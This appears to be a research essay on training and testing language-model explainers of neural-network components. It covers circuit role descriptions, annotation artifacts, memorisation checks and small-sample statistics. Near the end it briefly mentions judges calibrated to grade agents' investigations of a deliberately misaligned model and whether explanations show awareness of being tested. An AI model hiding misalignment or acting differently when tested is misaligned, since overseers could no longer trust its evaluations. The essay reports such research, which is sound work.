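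The task can be solved in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find which heads carry out each step, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a second prompt, in which three unrelated names replaced Mary, John and John. They let this change reach only a chosen destination, and only by routes that bypassed other heads. If the logit difference fell, the connection between the head and that destination had carried information about the names.

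Three "name-mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head number), had a large positive direct effect on the model's output. At the final "to", they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also passed the internal representations of many names directly through each head's output weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. So attention patterns, weights and interventions all support the description "copies the name it attends to". Two other heads, the "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they attend to.

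Name mover heads can copy any name, so something must direct them to the right one. The researchers next patched connections into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads had especially large effects, and patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These are called S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject, John. They attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position has the larger effect.

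S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from earlier heads. Using path patching, the researchers found four such heads. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John" with the help of "previous-token heads". When the researchers gave all four heads outputs with the wrong position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect, which indicates that these heads pass on the position rather than the name.

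### Gaps in the account

The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues call it a partial validation. They confirmed the attention pattern on random tokens, but didn't have time to check the weights to see whether the heads detect repetition and copy positions. They also didn't investigate how induction heads, which other researchers had described as continuing repeated sequences, come to supply a position in this circuit.

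More surprisingly, disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. The paper calls these heads "backup name movers", but that label describes what they do when the name movers are disabled. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. An explainer trained on the shared label would learn to give the same description to heads that behave in four different ways.

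The researchers also tested the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's logit difference, so good performance doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Those sets usually mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

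One prediction based on the account was successful. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make the model choose the wrong name more often. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the final sentence, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

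### Comparing an agent with the experts

Haklay and colleagues collected this account and five others to see whether an automated system could reproduce expert role descriptions.

| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward blocks | 2 |
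| Completing an acronym ("Chief Executive Officer", "CE") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

That makes 143 components in 25 groups, although the last circuit lists one head under three roles and another under two. The first row leaves out the eight backup heads.

Seven GPT-2 Small heads each belong to two of the circuits in the table. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, head 9.9 copies the name that isn't repeated, while in the acronym circuit it copies a capital letter. Head 6.9 is an induction head in the IOI circuit and retrieves the starting year in the greater-than circuit. A description of a head's role is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

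The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it received 20 prompts and the tools described earlier. It could also write its own prompts, propose hypotheses and request experiments until it settled on a description, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. In a simpler one-pass system, the same model wrote each description from a fixed set of results. In both systems, Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

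OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each machine-written description to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The researchers measured how often the match was right, both for single components and for groups. They also measured, without the judge, how closely the machine's grouping agreed with the experts'. They found both systems competitive with the human analyses, though usually short of a full match. The agent did about as well as the one-pass system, so its extra experiments brought no consistent gain on these measures.

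These accuracies are easy to overrate because the judge chose from only two to seven descriptions. In the LLaMA-7B circuit, 40 of the 64 entries are "value fetcher" heads, so a system that gave every head that description would be right 62.5% of the time. Using the most common description throughout would score 67% on the later-year task.

A match can also hide disagreement. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 promotes the human recipient of an action and is specialised for social interactions. A judge with six choices could easily match that to "name mover". But the agent also reported that patching the head didn't transfer specific names, which seems to conflict with the published claim that the head copies them. The agent's description also doesn't fit the head's copying of capital letters in acronyms.

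### Expert labels that fit only some of the time

When the agent disagreed with the experts, further checks sometimes supported the agent. A published account of the Pythia-160M circuit calls head 2.6 a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

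This is consistent with the published account of the circuit, since a head may attend to the previous token on indirect-object prompts and do something else in ordinary text, and 42% is still a lot for one position. But a reader would take "previous-token head" to describe what the head normally does, and an explainer trained on the label would learn to apply it to heads that mostly do something else.

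The value fetchers are a more serious case, because the researchers tested them on examples of the task itself. Each prompt lists which object is in which box, then stops just before naming the contents of one box. The heads are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object less than half the time. The best head did so in 90% of examples and the worst in 2%. For five heads, the output most strongly favoured a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the examples.

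A third test gave the label more support. If a head were suppressing the right answer, replacing its output with one from another prompt should often raise the right answer's probability. This happened in at most 18% of cases for every head. Many heads also chose the correct object more often than chance, which is about 14% in a prompt with seven boxes. "Value fetcher" may therefore be a fair description of what the 40 heads do together, but it is a poor description of many individual heads. Copying the group's description onto each head would create dozens of doubtful training examples from a single label.

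### What the model already knew

An agent can also match the experts because its language model was trained on their papers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results or web access. Its answer included all 16 heads that the published account assigns to five groups. Its only errors were two extra heads in the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the work less accurately. It got several heads right but attributed the work to Anthropic, when most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

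Claude could list the published roles when asked, but it gave little sign of this knowledge while analysing the heads. It never said that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terms, though the one-pass system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly.

A model can guess how a circuit works without remembering the paper that describes it. When asked about the LLaMA-7B circuit, Claude said it had no specific information, then proposed that early heads link objects to boxes, middle heads store and move that information, and late heads retrieve the object. This guess is broadly similar to the published account. Only a few kinds of mechanism could solve such simple tasks, so a reasonable guess will often resemble an expert's description.

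To find out whether Claude was using the experimental evidence, the researchers scrambled it. They randomly permuted each result, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to the wrong tokens, and mixed this with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{permuted}$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 on the indirect-object task. Both systems' scores barely changed up to about 0.7, then fell substantially.

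The stable scores are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem, because a lot of information survives at $\alpha = 0.7$. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name in every prompt. At least 0.24 remains there after corruption, while a false peak of 0.56 lands on a random token. The false peak is more prominent in any single prompt, but over ten prompts it moves around while the attention on the right name persists, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

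The fall at higher noise shows that the systems weren't simply reciting from memory. The agent's prompt gave the layer and number of the head, so a model answering purely from memory could have ignored the scrambled results. Memory may still have mattered when the evidence was clean. Claude might have remembered the list of possible roles and used the experiments to choose between them, and scrambling would hurt that strategy too. The prompt also told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, which may have stopped it from falling back on memory. A circuit published after the model's training would be a cleaner test.

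The same problem affects any explainer built on a recent language model. If the model's training data described the indirect-object circuit, a correct description of head 9.9 is weak evidence that the explainer could describe a head nobody has studied.

### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, giving one the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that control where the heads attend (KQ, for key and query) and those that control what they pass on (OV, for output and value). They measured each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and averaged the square roots:

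$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

If the two divergences were 0.04 and 0.16, the distance would be $(0.2+0.4)/2 = 0.3$.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all heads. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The results exclude the later-year task because the measure covers only attention heads.

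| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-pass, average | Best machine run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

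The experts' groups score higher than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that they reflect something real. But their scores are low in absolute terms. On the coloured objects task, a typical head is about as close to another group as to its own. The best machine runs score higher than the experts' groups on three tasks, although picking the best of many runs inflates their scores.

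Machine groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the experts. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the GPT-2 Small indirect-object circuit and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three others, but 0.03 for Pythia-160M. The low Pythia correlation may be partly because four of its seven expert groups contain a single head, which leaves no distances within the group to measure.

The measure's main limitation for choosing training examples is that it doesn't assess what a description says. The name movers would get the same score even if their description said that they count commas. The measure could also miss a shared function when two heads are in different layers, because each head's weights suit the kind of input its own layer receives. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It could help a person decide which heads may share a description, but someone would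 still have to test the description itself.

### When top exemplars mislead

Circuit researchers work from a narrow set of prompts, so their accounts may not hold for other inputs. People who describe neurons from top exemplars face a similar risk. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who saw only one collection would have confidently written a description that was wrong for the other two.

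Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activations had patterns in 82% of sets, about the same as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

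Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. The researchers recommend testing every description on several datasets.

Two years later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found comparable errors in GPT-4's top-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

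The same researchers also tested the descriptions by intervention. If a set of neurons represents years, then copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. The neurons as a whole did affect the answers, so the descriptions picked out the wrong ones.

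Vague wording was part of the trouble. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to prove wrong. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings or all Italian food. People write this way too, so having them write the descriptions doesn't solve the problem.

Researchers have since turned largely to SAE features and to systems that test their own descriptions. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that can steer the subject model and revise its descriptions of features. The agent's descriptions scored about the same as those from EleutherAI's simpler pipeline, which works from activating examples. Human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both. More evidence and expertise don't automatically produce higher-scoring descriptions, at least when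 a language model does the scoring.

### What a description should pass before training

A description should first state the subject model, the task, and whether it applies to one head or to a group. If it applies to a group, someone should test it on each member before using it as that member's label. For Pythia's head 2.6, a usable target might read "contributes to the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M; in general text, attends most to the previous token in 42% of cases". This is clumsier than "previous-token head", but the shorter label would teach the explainer something false.

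The description should then predict behaviour on inputs that its author didn't use. These inputs should come from more than one source and include near misses. Any pass mark is a choice, but even if a value fetcher only had to attend most to the correct object in at least half of the examples, which is a lenient rule, only 12 of the 40 would pass.

To test a claim about what a component causes, researchers need to predict the result of an intervention from the description before running it, including which answer should change and in which direction. Removing an important component may have little effect because backup heads can take over its role. Researchers should therefore also replace the component's output with one that carries different information, as Wang and colleagues did with names and positions.

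Other researchers should be able to repeat the work behind a published account of a circuit. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker suggests checking whether an agent's code carried out its stated plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether they hold in new scenarios. The same checks suit human research. Before using a circuit as a test example, researchers should also ask the explainer's base model about it without showing any evidence, and exclude the circuit if the model can already describe it.

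Of the groups in the indirect-object circuit, the name movers come closest to meeting this standard. The duplicate-token heads still need weight checks, which the researchers left out, and the eight backup heads need separate descriptions.

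## How does an explainer overfit a small verified set, and what guards against it?

Suppose a research group fine-tuned an explainer on a few dozen role descriptions that had passed those checks. An explainer overfits if it gets better at describing its training cases, or cases very like them, without getting better at describing other components. That could easily happen here, because the descriptions contain perhaps a thousand words in total, and a language model with billions of parameters can fit them without learning to interpret the evidence.

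### Three kinds of overfitting

The simplest kind of overfitting is memorising the training cases. Suppose the training set includes the name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 from GPT-2 Small, both described as "copies the name that isn't repeated", and the test set includes head 10.0 from the same circuit. The explainer can get head 10.0 right by repeating a sentence it memorised for similar evidence. Memorisation doesn't help with a head whose role is missing from the training descriptions.

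An explainer can also give the usual answer for a familiar task without using the evidence about the component. If the prompts are about Mary, John and a drink, and the head is in a late layer, "copies the remaining name" is a good guess. The explainer would then give the same description for a negative name mover, which instead lowers the remaining name's score. This can happen even if nothing in the training set resembles the test case, because the guess can come from what the explainer learned before fine-tuning.

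The last kind of overfitting is copying the annotator's habits. Suppose one annotator wrote all the training descriptions in the form "This head attends to X and copies it to the output". An explainer trained on them may write "and copies it to the output" about a head that copies nothing. An annotator who always lists three example tokens may train an explainer to list three when the evidence supports only one.

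Nobody appears to have trained a language-model explainer on a small human-verified set, so we don't know how often each failure would occur. Some evidence comes from other explainers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that strong results on a common test of explainers are possible without any access to the subject model's internals. It also finds that descriptions often reflect the explainer's world knowledge rather than the subject model's.

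The sample descriptions that He and colleagues published show copied habits. All six samples for Gemma-2-27B begin with "The neuron fires on", while none of the eleven for the two smaller models do. The training method was the same for all three models, so the phrase probably comes from the machine-written Neuronpedia labels for the larger one. The phrase is also inaccurate, because the explainer was describing SAE features, not neurons.

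### Why the loss rewards a writer's habits

Because cross-entropy counts every token of the reference description, most of the loss can come from the writer's usual phrasing. Take a description of 12 tokens, ten of which appear in everything this annotator writes and two of which are specific to the head. With invented probabilities, the loss might change like this:

| Explainer | Probability of each habitual token | Probability of each specific token | Loss |
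|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20.7 |
| Has learned only the phrasing | 0.95 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Has learned only the content | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16.3 |

Learning the phrasing removes three quarters of the loss, and learning what the head does removes about a fifth. The phrasing is also easier to learn, because every training example repeats it. The loss on held-out descriptions by the same annotator would fall in the same way, so a lower held-out loss isn't evidence that the explainer can interpret a head.

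Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated learned phrasing from learned content when deciding how strongly to insert an activation into their explainer. They trained the explainer once on correct labels and once on randomly reassigned ones, then compared the final losses. With random labels, the activation doesn't help, so the explainer can learn only what the descriptions have in common. In the example above, an explainer trained on random labels would reach a loss of about 5.1, while one that had learned both phrasing and content would reach 0.7. The difference of 4.4 is the part that depends on the evidence.

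They call this measure imperfect because a strongly inserted activation can shift the loss by itself. A large model can also memorise the labels in a small verified set, even random ones, if it trains on them enough times. The comparison should therefore use held-out descriptions.

### Similar failures in language datasets

Researchers encountered all of this earlier in natural language inference datasets. In this task, a model receives one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. For SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowdworkers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

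*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier to label hypotheses without their premises. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The classifier was picking up the crowdworkers' shortcuts. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction across the dataset. The instructions to workers may have made this worse. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis for "Two dogs are running through a field", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of true hypotheses. Guides for annotating neurons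 or heads will probably include examples too, and annotators are likely to repeat their wording.

These shortcuts also made good models look better than they were. The best of three models that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others.

Machine-written data has the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the crowdworkers', which suggests that language models share some patterns in their writing. Replacing human annotators with a language model therefore changes the patterns an explainer might copy but doesn't remove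 them.

A hypothesis-only classifier closely resembles an explainer that answers from the task and ignores the evidence. It is less like an explainer that copies wording, because the classifier reads the crowdworkers' sentences, whereas an explainer never receives the reference description of a test case. But an LM judge does receive that description and may give credit for familiar phrasing.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied individual writers in three datasets that recorded which crowdworker had written each example. Adding the writer's identity to the input raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of questions about scientific facts, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. BERT could often recognise prolific writers from their text alone,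 with an F1 of 0.8 for the worker who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

Next, they tested BERT on examples from writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for groups of five unfamiliar writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

BERT may have scored lower on some writers' examples because those writers asked harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the five most prolific writers in each dataset and moved between 10% and 30% of each one's held-out examples into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the low scores came from unfamiliar writers rather than hard questions. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, compared with 84 writers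 and about 5,500 examples in OpenBookQA. A verified set of neuron descriptions could easily be smaller than OpenBookQA and have a single writer, as with the 100 neurons that Transluce's expert described.

Imitation can also improve style while knowledge gets worse. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. After 150 million tokens, a LLaMA model wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%. That is close to the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT samples agree on this. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15%.

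GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so confident writing may sway an LM judge at least as easily as it sways a hurried person.

However, imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, its accuracy rose from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Describing components is also a narrow task, so this is a good sign for explainers. Gudibande and colleagues believe that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. If so, a small verified set could teach an explainer to report what it can already interpret, but probably couldn't teach it to interpret attention patterns if it had no ability to do so already.

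### A test for each failure

Recall is the easiest to test for, since it only requires leaving everything that resembles the test cases out of the training set. A random split doesn't do this, because the training set will usually include other heads from the same group as a test head. The table shows some other ways to split the 143 components that Haklay and colleagues collected from published accounts by experts.

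| Left out for testing | Tested | Left for training | What the two sets still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 14 | 129 | Circuits, tasks, models and writers |
| Both indirect-object circuits | 32 | 111 | GPT-2 Small |
| All three GPT-2 Small circuits | 38 | 105 | The indirect-object task, from Pythia-160M |
| The objects-in-boxes circuit | 64 | 79 | No task or subject model |

Leaving out only one of the indirect-object circuits would be a poor test, because the explainer could learn the roles from the other. Each row tests something different. For example, if the explainer does well on a new task but badly on a new subject model, it may have learned to interpret GPT-2 Small's activations in particular.

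The result should also be compared with that of copying the description of the nearest training case, as Li and colleagues did for features. For attention heads, the nearest case could be the training head with the most similar attention pattern and intervention results.

Leaving out a writer is harder because the six circuits come from six different papers. Every new circuit also has new writers, so a low score could be due to either. A second person could solve this by independently describing every component from the same evidence. The group could then train the explainer on one person's descriptions of five circuits and test it on both people's descriptions of the sixth. If the explainer matches the writer it was trained on much better than the other, it has probably learned that writer's habits.

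Researchers can test whether the explainer relies on the evidence by removing it and measuring how much the score falls. Haklay and colleagues' scrambling experiment did something similar for an agent. Swapping evidence between components would be more informative than adding noise. For example, researchers could give the explainer the usual indirect-object prompts and label the component as head 9.9, but supply the results for a duplicate-token head. An explainer that uses the evidence should describe the duplicate-token head, while one that relies on the task or the head's number will still write about copying names.

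He and colleagues test whether an explainer gives similar descriptions to dissimilar features. They took 2,000 held-out SAE features, found the 10% of pairs whose vectors were least similar, and measured what share of those pairs had descriptions among the most similar 10%. If the descriptions were unrelated to the vectors, the share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for their own explainer's. This test catches an explainer that calls many unrelated features "technical terms". It could miss a phrase that occurs in every description, because the phrase would make all pairs more similar and leave their ranking much the same.

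### How much can a small test set show?

The margin of error for a small test set is often larger than the effects researchers want to measure. If an explainer gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent test items right, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives:

| Independent test items | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 |
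| 100 | ±10 |
| 143 | ±8 |
| 163 | ±7.5 |
| 300 | ±5.5 |
| 1,550 | ±2.4 |

Haklay and colleagues' collection has 25 groups, so a score of 60% on the group descriptions would be consistent with a true accuracy from 41% to 79%. Testing all 143 components separately appears to reduce the margin of error to 8 points, and adding a seventh circuit with 20 heads would reduce it to 7.5.

But components of one circuit aren't independent. They share a task, a subject model and usually a writer, so an explainer will tend to get many of them right or wrong together. A standard correction replaces $n$ with a smaller effective number:

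$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results for two components of the same circuit, and $m$ is the average circuit size, weighted so that larger circuits count for more. For these six circuits, $m$ is about 39, because the objects-in-boxes circuit alone has 64 of the 143 components. Nobody knows $\rho$ for explainers. If it were 0.05, the 143 components would give about as much information as 49 independent ones, with a margin of error of 14 points. If it were 0.2, they would give about as much as 17, with a margin of 24 points. Six circuits are also too few to estimate $\rho$ well, so these margins are rough. Describing one head in a new circuit would usually add more information than describing another head in a circuit already included.

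Comparing two explainers on the same items gives narrower intervals, because an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The differences can still be hard to establish. When He and colleagues compared their explainer with GPT-5 on 300 features of Llama-3.1-8B, theirs led by 6.0 points in the steering test, with an interval from 0 to 12. A lead of that size would be difficult to detect with a few dozen circuit components.

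The same caution applies to their test with human readers, which is otherwise a good model for checking whether descriptions are useful. Three people read a feature's description and two texts on similar subjects, then tried to pick the text that activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 of 50 features with descriptions from He and colleagues' explainer, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25. The lead over the default labels is convincing, but even with three readers, the three-feature lead over Claude could easily be due to which 50 features were in the test.

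### Comparing the remedies

Having several people describe each component is the most direct remedy for an explainer copying annotators' habits. If three annotators word their descriptions differently, the explainer can't reduce its loss much by learning any one person's wording, but it can by learning the content they agree on. However, with three descriptions per component, 1,500 descriptions would cover 500 components instead of 1,500. *HypoNLI* (2020) makes a similar point about natural language inference data, where asking annotators for more varied wording would make the work slower and more expensive. Several annotators may also agree on something vague. MILAN had three annotators per neuron and still needed a correction for generic phrases.

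A language model can paraphrase each verified description at almost no cost, so the set can still cover many components. However, someone has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, since "attends to the previous token in 42% of cases" could easily become "usually attends to the previous token". The paraphrases will also reflect the model's own patterns of wording, so it would help to use more than one model. Paraphrases and descriptions by several writers both do little to prevent recall, because an explainer can memorise a head's role in any wording.

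Training fewer parameters limits how much an explainer can memorise. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each, whose product is added to it. With the setting He and colleagues used, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. They didn't compare LoRA with training all the weights, so their results don't show how much it helps. I expect it to reduce recall of training examples more than copied habits such as stock phrases, which take very little capacity to learn.

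To discourage the usual answer, researchers can change the loss so that it rewards use of the evidence. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) does this for inference by training a model to make the premise probable, given the hypothesis and the answer. For circuits, the same idea amounts to MILAN's score with the task $T$ added to both probabilities:

$$\log p(d \mid E, T) - \log p(d \mid T)$$

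Suppose the component is a negative name mover. "Copies the remaining name" might have a probability of 0.4 from the task alone and 0.5 with the evidence, which scores $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$. "Lowers the remaining name's score" might go from 0.02 to 0.3, which scores $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$. The correct description scores higher even though it is less probable. The gains in practice may be small. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a related method that gives less weight to examples a hypothesis-only model can already answer. Removing this method lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points, although SNLI's test set contains the same shortcuts and may hide some of the benefit.

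The remaining option is to reward a description for predicting activations, whatever its wording. The preference training used by He and colleagues does this. On one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round raised the input score by 20.3 points and the steering score by 5 points over imitation alone. For one feature, the explainer trained only on labels wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written to match that description activated the feature strongly. After two rounds of preference training, the description mentioned shipbuilding, commissioning, the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the texts written to match it activated the feature strongly.

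This reward has its own bias. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, the texts activated the features more reliably, but the steering score fell. They suggest that choosing the candidate with the highest activation favours narrow descriptions that leave out part of a feature's meaning. The reward also doesn't penalise harmless stock phrases, which is probably why "The neuron fires on" remained.

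Preference training still depends on the initial descriptions. He and colleagues divided 15,000 features between initial descriptions and two rounds of preference training. They got better results from 10,000 initial descriptions and 5,000 features reused in both rounds than from 5,000 initial descriptions and new features in each round. They didn't try starting from a few hundred human-verified descriptions. For circuits, the reward would have to come from correctly predicting the effects of interventions instead of activations.

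### Explainers that need no human descriptions

The main training stage of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders uses no reference descriptions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that makes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors.

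The verbalizer produces nonsense if it starts untrained, so both models were first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. This gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude's summaries consist of short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizer kept writing that way throughout. So an explainer can keep the style of the text it first learned from, even after long training that never rewards that style.

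The style seems to do little harm here. When the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the meaning. The same check would be useful for other explainers, because a description that predicts activations only in its original wording isn't much use to a reader.

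False details are a bigger problem. The verbalizer wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual errors. These tests cover only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's processing usually can't be checked against any text, so *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, doesn't call even an implausible explanation false.

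Natural language autoencoders describe what an activation contains at one position in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't reveal the algorithms a model carries out. They could reduce the need for human descriptions of activations, but not for role descriptions.

### Training, calibration or testing?

A research group with few verified descriptions has to choose between training on them and keeping them for testing. The case for training is strongest for role descriptions, because there is no large machine-written collection to use instead. It is also stronger when the explainer can already interpret the evidence and only needs to learn what a good description looks like. Gudibande and colleagues' narrow experiment suggests that a few thousand examples can be enough in that situation. Twenty-five groups from six circuits are far fewer, and training on them would leave almost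 nothing to test whether it had worked.

Researchers can use a small set of verified cases to calibrate an LM judge, which can then score thousands of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for reports by agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with them, and then kept the instructions fixed. Agreement on those 22 reports doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because the instructions were adjusted to fit them. Even if the judge had agreed with them on every one of 22 new reports, its true error rate could still have been as high as about 13%. For another judge, they graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement, with a margin of about 2.5 points. That is a much better check, but it applies only to that judge's task, which was to decide whether an explanation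 showed awareness of being tested.

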